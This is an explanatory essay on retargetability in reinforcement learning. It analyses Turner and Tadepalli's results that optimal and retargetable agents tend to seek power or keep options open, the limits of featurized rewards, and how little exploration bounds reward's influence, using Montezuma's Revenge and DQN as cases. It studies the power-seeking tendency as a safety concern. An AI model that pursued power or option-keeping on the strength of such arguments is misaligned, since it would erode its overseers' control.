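# Retargetability and exploration: can changing the reward steer an agent to states it never explores?

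## What retargetability means and where the question comes from

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives numbers called rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Designers would like to be able to change what the agent does by attaching the reward to something else and training again. Retargetability is a mathematical property that captures part of this flexibility. Whether a training method has it may depend on how much of the environment the agent explores while it learns. The first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari adventure game, shows why.

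The player starts on a platform in a temple full of deadly traps and can move in four directions or jump. The only item in the room is a key, which the player needs to get out. Swords, torches and amulets lie in other rooms. Suppose the designer can set only how many points a key, a sword, a torch and an amulet are each worth. To draw the agent out of the room, the designer might make the sword worth a thousand points and the key worth one. An agent that played perfectly would fetch the sword. But an agent that has never picked up the key has never earned a point, so the sword's value has not affected its training. Can any setting of the four values get that agent out of the room?

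### Rewards, policies and training

A *state* is a full description of the environment at one moment. In a game, the agent often has only an *observation*, the picture on the screen. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions based on what the agent observes, and a *reward function* assigns a number to each state or observation. An *optimal policy* gets as much reward as the environment allows, regardless of how the policy was found.

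A reward function over screens could, in principle, have a separate number for every screen that the game can show. Designers usually work with something much smaller. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, analyse a reward for *Montezuma's Revenge* that depends only on the items in the agent's inventory on the last screen of an episode, which is one run of the game:

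R = α_key × keys + α_sword × swords + α_torch × torches + α_amulet × amulets

This is a *featurized reward*. The item counts are the features, and the four adjustable numbers, written together as α, are the *feature weights*. If a sword is worth 5 and a key 2, an agent that finishes with one of each gets 7, and an agent that finishes with nothing gets 0.

The *training process* is the algorithm that takes a reward function and produces a policy, called the *trained policy*. Training involves chance (which actions the agent happens to try, for instance), so the same reward weights can produce different policies on different runs. Turner and Tadepalli therefore treat a training process as a map from reward weights to a probability distribution over policies, which in turn gives a distribution over courses of play. Here, p(leave | α) is the probability that training with reward weights α produces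 a policy whose final screen can be reached only by leaving the first room.

The reward function affects the policy only during training, so a designer who edits α afterwards changes nothing until training is run again. Turner and Tadepalli caution in a footnote that a capable trained policy is not necessarily best understood as trying to maximise reward, since the reward supplies the updates that shape the policy, and how the policy behaves in unfamiliar situations is a separate question.

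A state is *reachable* if some sequence of actions leads to it. It is *explored* if the learner has visited it at least once during training. The sword in *Montezuma's Revenge* is reachable from the starting platform, since a skilled player can get it, but it is unexplored for a learner that has never picked up the key. Optimal policies depend on the reachable states, because "optimal" means best among all possible ways of playing. A learner that works only from the rewards it receives gets information only from the states it has explored.

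### From optimal agents to trained ones

The formal work on this question began with a dispute about power. Steve Omohundro, Nick Bostrom, Stuart Russell and others had argued that highly intelligent agents would tend to seek power whatever their goals. Critics replied that this worry projects human instincts onto machines. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, published at NeurIPS in 2021), Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to clarify the dispute with proofs. They used optimal policies to represent highly intelligent agents and Markov decision processes, models made of states, actions and the probabilities of moving between states, to represent the agents' environments. They asked which actions are optimal for *most* reward functions.

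One of their examples is the video game Pac-Man, with the usual rules of movement but a varying reward function in place of the usual score. When a ghost stands to the left of the player, most reward functions make it optimal not to go left, at least for an agent that maximises its long-run average reward. Going left would kill the player, and death leads only to a single frozen "game over" state, while a living player can still reach thousands of other long-run outcomes.

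These theorems cover only optimal policies. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal in complex environments. They expected their main conclusions to carry over to learned policies but left that to later work. Turner later became much more critical of starting from optimal policies. In a May 2023 note at the top of *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his blog post about the optimal-policy results, he called the post correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. He wrote that the post gave an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning, and that the 2022 paper's treatment was more realistic.

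In that paper, Turner and Tadepalli argue that the tendencies come from retargetability and do not require optimality. Many procedures that are far from optimal are retargetable too. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which includes both papers as chapters, adds that useful training processes are often retargetable, because a method that can train a robot only to clean rooms is less useful than one that can train it for whatever task the designer rewards.

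Turner and Tadepalli bring in exploration in section 4.3 of the 2022 paper, where they propose that better reinforcement-learning algorithms are more retargetable because they explore better. They contrast DQN, a 2015 algorithm that they think cannot leave the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge* under any item weights, with Go-Explore, a later algorithm built to explore, which they expect to be highly retargetable. From this they predict that sufficiently advanced training will tend to produce power-seeking agents. Their argument is semi-formal and relies on other researchers' published results, and they "speculate" that more impressive algorithms are more retargetable in general.

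### Three outcomes and six orderings

The simplest example of the definition also comes from Pac-Man. Turner and Tadepalli reduce the game to three possible endings: the ghost kills the player, the player eats a cherry, or the player eats an apple. Going left leads to the ghost, and going right leads to either fruit. Let A be the set containing only the ghost, and B the set containing the two fruits.

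Suppose the agent always picks the ending with the highest utility, and the utilities are 10 for the ghost, 5 for the cherry and 0 for the apple. The agent then goes left and dies. There are six ways to assign these three numbers to the three endings, and the set of six assignments is the *orbit* of the original one.

| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Ending chosen | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | ghost | A |
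| 10 | 0 | 5 | ghost | A |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | cherry | B |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | cherry | B |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | apple | B |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | apple | B |

Two of the six assignments lead to death and four lead to survival, because each ending gets the top number equally often and two of the three endings require staying alive. This split doesn't depend on fruit being good for the player.

The general definition replaces the utility function with any parameter θ, which could be a list of feature weights or some other setting, and writes p(A | θ) for the probability that the agent ends up in A. In definition 3.3, Turner and Tadepalli call a decision-making procedure *simply retargetable* from A to B if there is one permutation φ, a fixed way of rearranging the parameter's entries, such that for every θ:

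if p(A | θ) > p(B | θ), then p(A | φ·θ) < p(B | φ·θ).

The same rearrangement has to work for every setting that favours A. In the Pac-Man case, swapping the ghost's utility with the cherry's works. It turns (10, 5, 0) into (5, 10, 0) and (10, 0, 5) into (0, 10, 5). Whenever the ghost has the strictly highest utility, the swap gives the cherry that utility.

An agent can be retargetable from one outcome to another without being retargetable in the opposite direction. The utility-maximising agent is retargetable from the ghost to the fruits but not from the fruits to the ghost, because a rearrangement would have to map the four fruit-favouring rows of the table to four different ghost-favouring rows, and there are only two.

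### The counting theorem

Proposition 3.4 in Turner and Tadepalli's paper states that if a procedure is simply retargetable from A to B, then in every orbit at least as many settings favour B as favour A. The proof pairs each A-favouring setting in an orbit with the setting produced by applying φ to it, which favours B by assumption. Because φ is a permutation, it can be undone, so no two A-favouring settings have the same partner.

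With more than one suitable rearrangement the conclusion gets stronger. Definition 3.5 calls a procedure retargetable from A to B *n* times over when, for each orbit, there are *n* permutations that meet three conditions:

- each permutation turns every A-favouring setting in the orbit into one that favours B;
- the rearranged settings are still settings that the designer is allowed to use;
- different permutations never produce the same rearranged setting, even when they start from different ones.

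By Theorem 3.6, every orbit then contains at least *n* times as many settings favouring B as favouring A, because each A-favouring setting now has *n* partners instead of one and the third condition rules out counting any partner twice. B therefore does at least as well as A in at least *n*/(*n*+1) of the settings in every orbit. In Pac-Man, *n* = 2 because the ghost's number can be swapped with the cherry's or the apple's. The guaranteed share is two thirds, which matches the four rows out of six in the table.

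The parameter need not be a utility function at all. Turner and Tadepalli give the example of an agent with a dial numbered from 1 to 6, which goes to the ghost if the dial is at 1 and to a fruit otherwise. Exchanging 1 with any of the other five numbers retargets it, so here *n* is 5. Nor does the agent have to choose well. They check several rules on the same six Pac-Man assignments:

- An agent that always picks the *lowest* utility still ends up with a fruit in four cases out of six.
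- An agent that picks endings at random, with better ones exponentially more likely, chooses the ghost with probability 0.993 when the ghost has 10, and with probability 0.007 or less when it does not.
- A "satisficer" that picks at random among endings worth at least 3 always takes a fruit when the ghost has 0, and otherwise has an even chance of either. No assignment makes the ghost more likely than a fruit.

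The theorem requires B to contain *copies* of A, meaning that relabelling the outcomes carries A onto separate parts of B. Having more options than A is not enough. Suppose that going right offers two gambles instead of a free choice of fruit. One gives a 70% chance of the cherry and a 30% chance of the apple, and the other reverses the chances. B still has two options against A's one. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 9 and 0 to the ghost and the two fruits. The ghost is the best choice in the two where it is worth 10. It is also the best choice in the two where it is worth 9, because the better gamble then has an expected utility of 7. The side with fewer options is therefore better in four of the six assignments.

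The word "most" counts every member of an orbit equally. Turner and colleagues point out in a footnote to the earlier paper that people may be more likely to specify some members than others. For example, a game designer who wants Pac-Man to survive does not choose a reward function at random. The theorem gives the proportion of settings that lead to a given outcome. Estimating the probability that a real project ends up there also requires knowing how designers choose their settings.

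### Retargetable and steerable

The formal definition of "retargetable" is weaker than the ordinary sense of the word, which suggests an agent that goes where the reward directs it. For example, an agent that ignores its utility function and picks one of the three Pac-Man endings at random reaches a fruit with probability 2/3 and the ghost with probability 1/3 under every setting of that function. Turner and Tadepalli count this agent as retargetable from the ghost to the fruits, and remark in a parallel example that such cases are trivial. The agent qualifies because Definition 3.3 applies only to settings under which the agent is more likely to reach the ghost than a fruit, and here there are none.

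Their example of an agent that is not retargetable is a "stubborn" one that always goes to the ghost. Every parameter setting favours A, so no rearrangement helps. Yet a stubborn agent that always went to the cherry would pass the test, for the same reason that the random one does, even though it too ignores its parameters.

Designers usually want to know whether changing the reward parameters in fact changes the outcome of the trained policy. A training process is *steerable* if it does. The random agent is retargetable but not steerable. An agent can also be steerable towards an outcome without being retargetable to it. The utility-maximising Pac-Man agent is not retargetable from the fruits to the ghost, but a designer can make it meet the ghost by giving the ghost the highest value. So a proof of retargetability does not establish that the reward affects the outcome, nor does a failure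 of retargetability in one direction rule that out.

Both properties also depend on which parameters the designer can adjust. If θ has a separate entry for every screen, a permutation can move reward from any screen to any other, but if θ is the list of four item weights, a permutation can only reassign values among keys, swords, torches and amulets. When all the entries are equal, permuting them changes nothing. So if training with four zeros produces an agent that stays in the first room, no permutation can satisfy the definition for that setting, which is one reason Turner and Tadepalli leave the all-zero reward out of their analysis of learning algorithms.

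The choice of A and B matters just as much. Suppose the agent in *Montezuma's Revenge* will die unless its first move is down the ladder. A procedure that is retargetable across first *moves* will tend not to choose down, because down is only one of five moves, whereas one that is retargetable across final *outcomes* will tend to choose it, because nearly all the outcomes require it. Choosing at random is ambiguous in the same way. Turner and Tadepalli consider an agent that picks a random final screen and then plays to reach it, which usually takes it out of the first room, and they distinguish this from pressing random buttons.

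Learning can produce an agent that is both retargetable and steerable if the agent explores enough. Turner and Tadepalli's simplest learner chooses among five actions with fixed but unknown rewards. On each trial it usually repeats the action that has looked best so far, but with a small probability ε it explores. After T trials it settles on the action with the highest reward it has seen. The chance that it has found the best action is at least 1 − (1 − ε/4)^T, which is about 92% for ε = 0.1 and 100 trials. If the highest reward moves to another action, the learned choice moves with it. Turner and Tadepalli prove that this learner is retargetable four times over from any one action to the other four.

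In that problem every reward is a single action away. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, by contrast, the sword is behind a locked door, and reaching the key takes a long series of correct moves past things that kill the player. A learner that never completes the series stays in the first room whatever the four weights are, like the stubborn agent that always goes to the ghost. It is neither retargetable out of the room nor steerable by α, even though the sword is reachable and an optimal policy would collect it.

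## How far reward weights can steer an optimal agent

Changing the sword's reward has no effect on a learner that never finds the sword. To see how much of this problem comes from learning, we can ask how far the four item weights could steer an agent that has nothing left to learn. Turner and Tadepalli describe such an agent for *Montezuma's Revenge*. It considers every screen it could see after 1,000 steps, picks the one with the highest reward and plays the moves that lead there. If several screens tie, it picks one at random. The game is deterministic, so the agent always ends on the screen it picked.

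### A separate number for every screen

Turner and Tadepalli first let the designer give each screen its own reward. They call a reachable final screen a "leave" screen if the agent can see it only after leaving the first room, and a "stay" screen otherwise. Let *n* be the number of leave screens divided by the number of stay screens, rounded down. According to their proposition C.4, every orbit contains at least *n* times as many reward functions that favour a leave screen as favour a stay screen.

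Suppose there are 2 stay screens and 7 leave screens, so *n* is 3. Six of the leave screens can be grouped into three separate pairs. If a reward function makes a stay screen the best, swapping the two stay screens' rewards with those of any one pair makes a leave screen the best. Each reward function that makes staying best therefore corresponds to three that make leaving best, and the counting theorem guarantees that leaving does at least as well as staying in three quarters of the orbit. When all the rewards differ, the exact share is 7/9, because each of the nine screens gets the top reward equally often.

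Turner and Tadepalli give no figure for *n* in the real game, but they argue that it is very large because leaving the room opens up many more combinations of points, inventories and surroundings. They also consider a player who leaves, comes back, and finishes on a screen that was also available to someone who opened the door but never went through it. That screen counts as a stay screen even though the player left. Counting by final screens can therefore only understate how often the agent leaves, so the same ratio holds for leaving itself.

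With this kind of reward, the designer can send the optimal agent to any reachable screen by giving that screen a reward of 1 and every other screen 0. But writing down a number for every possible screen is impractical, and Turner and Tadepalli say a typical reward function of this kind would look like random noise to a person.

### Four item weights

The featurized reward depends only on how many keys, swords, torches and amulets the agent holds on the final screen. An agent that stays in the first room can finish with nothing, (0, 0, 0, 0), or with the key, (1, 0, 0, 0). An agent that leaves can also finish with only a sword, only a torch or only an amulet. According to Proposition C.9, in every orbit of the weights, at least three times as many settings favour leaving as favour staying.

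The number three comes from the three items outside the room. Take the weights 8, 5, 2 and 1 and suppose for now that the agent can finish with just one item. It picks whichever item is worth 8. Swapping the key's weight with each of the other three gives these settings:

| Key | Sword | Torch | Amulet | Best single item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 2 | 1 | key |
| 5 | 8 | 2 | 1 | sword |
| 2 | 5 | 8 | 1 | torch |
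| 1 | 5 | 2 | 8 | amulet |

There are 24 ways to assign four different weights to four items. The key gets the largest weight, 8, in six of them, because the other three weights can be arranged in six ways. Another item gets the 8 in the remaining 18. Only the ranking of the weights matters, so raising the 8 to 1,000 would not change which item the agent picks.

The guaranteed ratio in every orbit of the full reward over screens was the number of leave screens per stay screen. With item weights, the guaranteed ratio falls to three, however many rooms and screens the game has, because rearranging the weights can only move value among four items.

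Three is a minimum, and the agent's tendency to leave is stronger if it can carry more than one item. Turner and Tadepalli list "one sword and one key" among the inventories available a few rooms away. With the weights in the first row of the table, that pair is worth 13 and the key alone is worth 8. As long as the pair is available, no set of positive weights keeps an optimal agent in the first room, and it leaves even under the six settings that rank the key first. To make it stay, a designer would have to give the other items negative weights, and even then the agent would leave if there were a second key elsewhere.

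It therefore matters whether the designer may use negative weights. Proposition C.9 is about all weights, but two steps of its proof, and the proof's last line, cover only positive ones. With positive weights, finishing with nothing is never the best outcome, so the proof needs to consider only the single items. If all four weights are negative, finishing with nothing is the best outcome, and we can't determine what the agent does by comparing single items.

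The conclusion still seems to be right. When the four weights are all different and none of them is zero, there are three cases:

- All four weights are negative. The agent picks at random among the screens that show an empty inventory, and Turner and Tadepalli argue that the vast majority of those require leaving the room.
- At least one weight is positive, but the key's weight is not the highest. The item with the highest weight is then worth more than anything in the first room, so the agent leaves.
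- The key's weight is positive and the highest. The agent may stay, but each of the three swaps gives that weight to an item outside the room.

Each setting that could favour staying thus has three partners that favour leaving, as the proposition requires.

### Outcomes that share the same features

Many final screens show the player holding only a sword, but in different places, such as in another room, on a ladder or next to a skull. These screens all earn the same reward under every setting of α, so the designer can send the agent to fetch the sword but cannot use α to control where it goes afterwards.

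The same limit applies when the agent collects reward at every step. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe each policy π by its *feature expectations*:

μ(π) = E[ φ(s₀) + γ φ(s₁) + γ² φ(s₂) + … ]

Here φ(s) is the list of features of state s, and γ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later steps count for less. The feature expectations are therefore the average amount of each feature that the policy collects, with a discount for delay. If the reward is α · φ(s), meaning each feature times its weight, added up, then the weights can come outside the average, and the expected total reward of the policy is simply

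α · μ(π).

In the *Montezuma's Revenge* example, the reward depends only on the last screen, so μ(π) is the average number of each item the agent holds at the end. Two policies with the same feature expectations earn the same expected reward whatever the weights are.

Abbeel and Ng used this fact to let a program learn tasks such as driving from a human expert without being told how the expert trades off safety, speed and lane position. If the program finds a policy with the same feature expectations as the expert's, it does as well as the expert under the expert's weights, even if it never recovers those weights. The same fact restricts a designer who wants to redirect an agent. If the features record collisions and lane position but not the distance to the car in front, a driver who tailgates without crashing can score as well as one who keeps back.

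One of Abbeel and Ng's experiments shows how coarse the control can be. They divided a grid of 128 by 128 cells into 64 blocks of 16 by 16, with one feature for each block. A designer with these features can make a block attractive but can't make any one of its 256 cells more rewarding than the others. The agent might still prefer some cells, because 30% of moves fail and send it in a random direction, which makes the middle of a rewarding block safer than its edge. That preference comes from how the environment works, and the designer can't reverse it by giving one cell in the block more reward.

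Because μ(π) is an average, it also doesn't capture how much the results vary. A policy that always finishes with one key has the same feature expectations as a policy that finishes with two keys half the time and none otherwise, so no weight on keys will make an optimal agent prefer the first policy.

### Compromises that weights never select

Some outcomes have features of their own and are still out of reach. Imagine a cleaning robot with two features: the fraction of the kitchen it cleans and the fraction of the hall. Its battery allows four outcomes. It can stay on its charger, (0, 0), clean the whole kitchen, (1, 0), clean the whole hall, (0, 1), or clean 40% of each, (0.4, 0.4), since moving between the rooms uses up power. Here is what each outcome is worth under a few choices of weights:

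| Weights (kitchen, hall) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.4, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| (3, 1) | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1.6 |
| (1, −2) | 0 | 1 | −2 | −0.4 |
| (−1, −1) | 0 | −1 | −1 | −0.8 |

The compromise never comes first, and trying more weights will not help. The point (0.4, 0.4) is a weighted average of the other three:

(0.4, 0.4) = 0.4 × (1, 0) + 0.4 × (0, 1) + 0.2 × (0, 0)

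The reward is linear in the features, so the reward of the compromise is the same weighted average of the other three rewards and can't exceed the highest of them. The compromise can tie for the highest reward only if the other three outcomes have equal rewards, which happens only when both weights are zero.

The set of all weighted averages of some points is their *convex hull*. No choice of weights makes an outcome inside the convex hull of the others the unique best. If the list of outcomes is finite, some choice of weights makes any given outcome outside the convex hull of the others the unique best. For example, if the robot could clean 60% of each room, a weight of 1 on each room would make that the unique best outcome, because it would score 1.2 and cleaning one whole room would score 1. If the robot could clean exactly 50% of each, equal positive weights would only produce a tie with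 cleaning one whole room.

Abbeel and Ng report that engineers often adjust a reward function by hand until the agent behaves as they want, and that they themselves, though competent drivers, could not confidently write down the right weights for driving well. Designers could waste a lot of time adjusting weights if the behaviour they want is a compromise inside the convex hull, because no choice of weights will make an optimal agent adopt it reliably.

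A designer can partly get around this without changing the features by training several policies with different reward weights and choosing one at random at the start of each run. Abbeel and Ng show that the mixture's feature expectations are the average of the individual policies' feature expectations, weighted by the probability of choosing each policy. With *k* features, a mixture of at most *k* + 1 policies can reach any point in the convex hull of the feature expectations of the policies found. The cleaning robot could clean the kitchen on 40% of days, the hall on 40%, and nothing on the rest. Its long-run average would be (0.4, 0.4), but it would never clean part of both rooms on the same day, even though the designer may have wanted that.

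If all the weights are zero, every reachable final screen ties, and permuting the weights changes nothing. The outcome then depends entirely on how the agent breaks ties. Turner and Tadepalli's idealised agent picks at random among all reachable final screens, so it usually leaves the first room. An agent that broke ties by moving as little as possible would stay there.

### Choosing the features as well as the weights

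All of these limits depend on which features the designer has chosen. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, make the separation between features and weights explicit. They define the *successor features* of an action a in a state s, under a policy π, as the discounted amount of each feature that the agent can expect to collect if it takes that action now and follows π from then on:

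ψ(s, a) = E[ φₜ₊₁ + γ φₜ₊₂ + γ² φₜ₊₃ + … | the agent takes a in s at time t, then follows π ]

The value of the action under that policy is then α · ψ(s, a). Successor features are the feature expectations from a particular state and first action onwards. Take a policy that reliably fetches only the sword. If we ignore discounting, its successor features on the starting platform are (0, 1, 0, 0) for the correct first move, and (0, 0, 0, 0) for a first move that kills the player. These numbers depend on the game and on the policy but not on what a sword is worth. When the designer changes α, the same list of numbers gets a new price. (Barreto and colleagues use this to carry over what an agent has learned to new rewards.)

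With the features fixed, each choice of weights defines a different task in the same environment. Barreto and colleagues give two examples: an animal that values food and water differently as it gets hungry or thirsty, and a factory whose products stay the same while their prices change. The designer needs new features to define a task outside this family.

They also point out that writing a reward as weighted features is no restriction if the designer can pick any features, because one of them could be the desired reward. For the cleaning robot, the designer could add a third feature equal to the smaller of the two cleaned fractions. This feature is 0.4 for the compromise and 0 for the other three outcomes, so a weight of 1 on it and 0 on the other two features makes the compromise the unique best outcome. The earlier convex-hull argument no longer applies, because the compromise is not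 an average of the other outcomes once the new feature is included.

Each added feature requires another weight, though. At the extreme, Barreto and colleagues describe a separate feature for every combination of state, action and next state. The 128-by-128 grid with four actions would then need more than a billion weights instead of 64. A few well-chosen features are much easier to manage, but to choose them the designer has to know in advance which differences between outcomes will matter.

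### Tasks that no reward of the standard kind can express

Some tasks cannot be expressed by a Markov reward, even with complete freedom over the features. A *Markov* reward, the kind normally used in reinforcement learning, depends on what is happening now and not on the earlier history. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) examines three ways of specifying a task: as a set of acceptable policies, as a ranking of policies, or as a ranking of the trajectories they produce. A reward function expresses a task if the resulting values agree with the specification. Theorem 4.1 shows that, for each type of specification, some environments have tasks that no Markov reward can express.

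An agent goes through two doorways in sequence and turns left or right at each. The designer accepts left–left and right–right but wants to rule out the two mixed routes. The agent's state at the second doorway does not record its first turn, so the reward for the second turn cannot depend on the first. A route's total is the sum of its two turn rewards. The two acceptable routes together include each of the four possible turn rewards once, and so do the two mixed routes, so both pairs have the same combined total. If both acceptable routes earn 10, the mixed routes average 10 as well, and at least one of them earns 10 or more. Therefore, no reward of this kind makes both acceptable routes optimal and both mixed routes worse.

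The designer can still easily get the agent to follow one acceptable route by rewarding left turns at both doorways. However, the reward cannot make both acceptable routes equally good while ruling out the others. To do that, the designer could change the state so that it records the first turn, and then reward the second turn for matching it.

The theorem also leaves open how common such tasks are. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* gives algorithms that efficiently construct a suitable reward function when one exists and report when none does. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) notes that the earlier paper gives only a counterexample for each type of task, and derives necessary and sufficient conditions for three more specific classes: tasks with several objectives, risk-sensitive tasks, and "modal" tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does.

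### What the idealised agent already knows

All of these results begin with a complete list of outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli note that one could in principle compute their idealised agent's choice by searching through every possible sequence of moves. With five actions and 1,000 steps there are about 10⁶⁹⁹ sequences, and they acknowledge that real systems use reinforcement learning instead. Abbeel and Ng make a similar simplification. Their method repeatedly calls on a reinforcement-learning algorithm that they assume returns an optimal policy, and in the grid experiments they used an exact solver. (An agent that acts optimally while still uncertain about its environment is a different case, since it has to decide whether finding out more is worth the cost.)

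In proposition C.9, the list of outcomes includes the sword, the torch and the amulet before the agent moves, so giving the sword the highest weight is enough to redirect the agent. If the list contained only the two inventories available in the first room, an empty one and one holding a single key, the key would be the best outcome under all 24 orderings of the weights.

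## Why reward in unvisited states does not reach the learner

A reinforcement-learning algorithm has to discover the possible outcomes by acting. Turner and Tadepalli note in a footnote that if the agent can't work out how to leave the first room, reward outside the room can never affect the learned policy. But learners explore partly at random, so they usually reach such states very rarely rather than never, and the reward there might still have some influence. A short argument, which is not in their paper, puts an upper limit on that influence.

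### Two training runs with the same random seed

Suppose two reward functions differ only on a set of states D. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, raising the sword's weight from 1 to 1,000 changes the reward only for screens that show the player holding a sword, so D consists of those screens. If we train the same algorithm once with each reward function, using the same random seed, both runs start from the same policy and use the same random numbers for exploratory moves and for chance events in the environment.

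On the first step, both agents are in the same state and choose the same action. Unless that step enters D, both receive the same reward and make the same update, so they are still identical on the second step. The same reasoning applies to each later step until they enter D, so if they reach D, they first do so on the same step. The runs can differ only after that. If training ends before they enter D, the two trained policies are the same.

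Let h be the *hitting probability*, the chance that training ever visits D. For a fraction 1 − h of random seeds, the two reward functions produce the same trained policy and therefore the same outcome. So for any set of outcomes X,

|p(X | R₁) − p(X | R₂)| ≤ h.

Suppose that training with the original reward produces an agent that leaves the first room with probability q, where q is below one half. After the change, the probability of leaving is at most q + h. To make leaving more likely than staying, the designer therefore needs

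h > 1/2 − q.

If the agent originally leaves in 2% of runs, for example, training has to reach D in more than 48% of runs.

The hitting probability grows with the length of training. Suppose that in each episode the chance of reaching D for the first time is at most one in a million. After N episodes, h is at most 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^N:

| Episodes | Highest possible h |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.010 |
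| 100,000 | 0.095 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.632 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.950 |

With 100,000 episodes, no change to the reward on D can shift the probability of any outcome by more than 9.5 percentage points. The bound does not depend on the size of the reward, so this limit is the same whether the designer raises the sword's weight to a thousand or a billion. The limit passes 50 percentage points at about 693,000 episodes.

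The actual effect can be much smaller than h, since an agent may visit D and learn nothing from it. The exact change is

p(X | R₁) − p(X | R₂) = h × [p(X | R₁, D visited) − p(X | R₂, D visited)].

If training reaches D in half of all runs, and changing the reward alters the outcome in only a tenth of those, the probability of leaving changes by at most 5 percentage points.

The bound is only useful if we compare the right pair of rewards. Turner and Tadepalli describe an agent that gets a reward of 1 in the initial state and 0 everywhere else, so any reasonable algorithm learns to stay put. The designer then swaps the reward of the initial state with the reward for finishing the game. These two reward functions differ in the initial state, which every run visits, so h is 1 and the bound allows any change. But the new reward differs from a reward of zero everywhere only at the end of the game.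 A learner that almost never finishes the game will therefore end up with almost the same distribution of behaviour as it would with no reward. The swap may stop it from staying in the initial state, but it is very unlikely to make it learn to win.

The same comparison applies to the four item weights. Every other item is behind a door that needs the key, so the chance that training ever picks up the key is an upper limit on the combined influence of all four weights. In Turner and Tadepalli's main example, the agent is rewarded only at the end of an episode, for items it still holds, so the relevant chance is even smaller.

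An algorithm that explores only some states can be only partly controlled by changing the reward. Turner and Tadepalli imagine an algorithm that can also explore the three rooms to the right of the first one, where it finds a sword. The reward weight on the sword now affects training. The algorithm still doesn't reach the torch or the amulet, which are further away, so swapping their reward weights has no effect on training.

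Neural networks generalise, so a network trained on points for a key may also predict points for a sword. But it learns from the same experience in both runs, so it predicts the same reward whether the sword is worth 1,000 points or −1,000. If generalisation happens to lead the agent to the sword, the agent has visited D and the two runs can diverge.

The argument assumes that the learner gets information about the reward on D only by visiting D. Some training code violates this assumption unintentionally. For instance, if the code divides all rewards by the largest weight, making the sword more valuable lowers the reward for the key, and the learner can detect that change in the first room. The argument also doesn't cover a learner that can read the reward formula or that starts from demonstrations chosen with the reward in mind.

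### A learner that explores too little

Turner and Tadepalli's five-action learner illustrates the bound. Each trial explores with probability ε, picking one of the four actions that do not currently look best, so it has an ε/4 chance of trying any particular one of them. This gives the guarantee of 1 − (1 − ε/4)^T in Lemma C.1 of their appendix. The guarantee is for the worst case, because an action is tried far more often while it looks best. A single try is enough in their set-up because each action always gives the same reward and the learning rate is 1, so the learner replaces its old estimate with the latest reward. If rewards were noisy, one unlucky try could make the best action look worse than another.

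With 100 trials, lowering ε from 0.1 to 0.01 cuts the guarantee from about 0.92 to 0.22. At ε = 0.01, the learner needs about 1,000 trials to reach 0.92.

Suppose the first action gives a reward of 5 and the other four give 1. The learner's starting estimates are 5 for the first action and 0 for the others, so it settles on the first. The designer now raises the second action's reward from 1 to 10, so D is just the second action. Every run that tries the second action ends up choosing it, and every other run stays with the first. The probability of choosing the second action rises from 0 to exactly h, which is 92% for ε = 0.1 and 22% for ε = 0.01. This example reaches the limit, so no smaller limit could hold for all learners.

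Turner and Tadepalli's proof that this learner is retargetable four times over also requires a large enough ε. The proof treats the chance of finding the best action in 100 trials as approximately 1, which is reasonable for ε = 0.1 but not for ε = 0.01. If the first action has reward 10 and the second has reward 5, swapping the rewards produces the situation above, and the learner with ε = 0.01 stays with the first action in 78% of runs.

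### Does DQN never touch the key?

DQN, short for deep Q-network, explores in much the same way. Its neural network estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect after taking action a in state s. Nair, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe the algorithm before presenting a version that runs on many machines. It repeats three steps:

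1. The agent takes a random action with probability ε, and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate.
2. It stores the state, the action, the reward r and the next state s′ in a replay memory.
3. It draws stored steps at random and moves the estimate for each one towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the best next action.

The item weights α can affect training only through the reward r, so as long as every stored reward is zero, the updates are the same for every α.

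In appendix C.4, Turner and Tadepalli argue that DQN is in this position in *Montezuma's Revenge*:

- Nair and colleagues report a score of zero for ordinary DQN.
- Therefore DQN never gets the first key.
- Therefore it never gets any other item, because the key is needed to leave the room.
- Therefore every reward it receives in training is zero, whatever the item weights are.
- Therefore its trained behaviour is the same for every α, and it stays in the first room.

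They infer this from the published score and did not train DQN with different item weights. If the second step is right, then h is zero and the rest follows for any α. But an agent that scores zero in testing may still have picked up the key in training.

Nair and colleagues tested each agent in two ways. In the first, the agent played from the start of the game after doing nothing for a random number of frames. In the second, it took over from 100 positions sampled from a professional player's game, and only the score it earned itself counted. Gorila is their distributed version of DQN, with 100 copies acting in parallel.

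| Test | Random play | DQN | Gorila | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the start | 0 | 0 | 4.16 | 4,366.7 |
| From points in a human's game | 25 | 50 | 84 | 4,182 |

The zero score is real, but it is an average over 30 test episodes of at most five minutes each. A policy that picked up the key in 5% of its episodes would still have about a 21% chance of never picking it up in 30 independent episodes. Training is far longer than the test and includes more random moves. In Gorila's training, ε started at 1, making every move random, and fell to 0.1 over the first million updates. A learner could therefore pick up the key several times in training, fail to learn how to do it again, and score zero in the test.

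Gorila's score of 4.16, though only about a thousandth of the human's, gives a more direct reason for doubt. By Turner and Tadepalli's description, the game awards points for acquiring items, opening doors and completing the level, so an agent that begins at the start has to get the key before it can score anything else. Gorila must therefore have reached the key in some test episodes. It uses the same basic exploration rule as DQN, only with many more copies.

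The second row of the table doesn't show whether DQN can leave the first room, because many of the starting points used there may already be outside it. Random play also scored points from these starting points.

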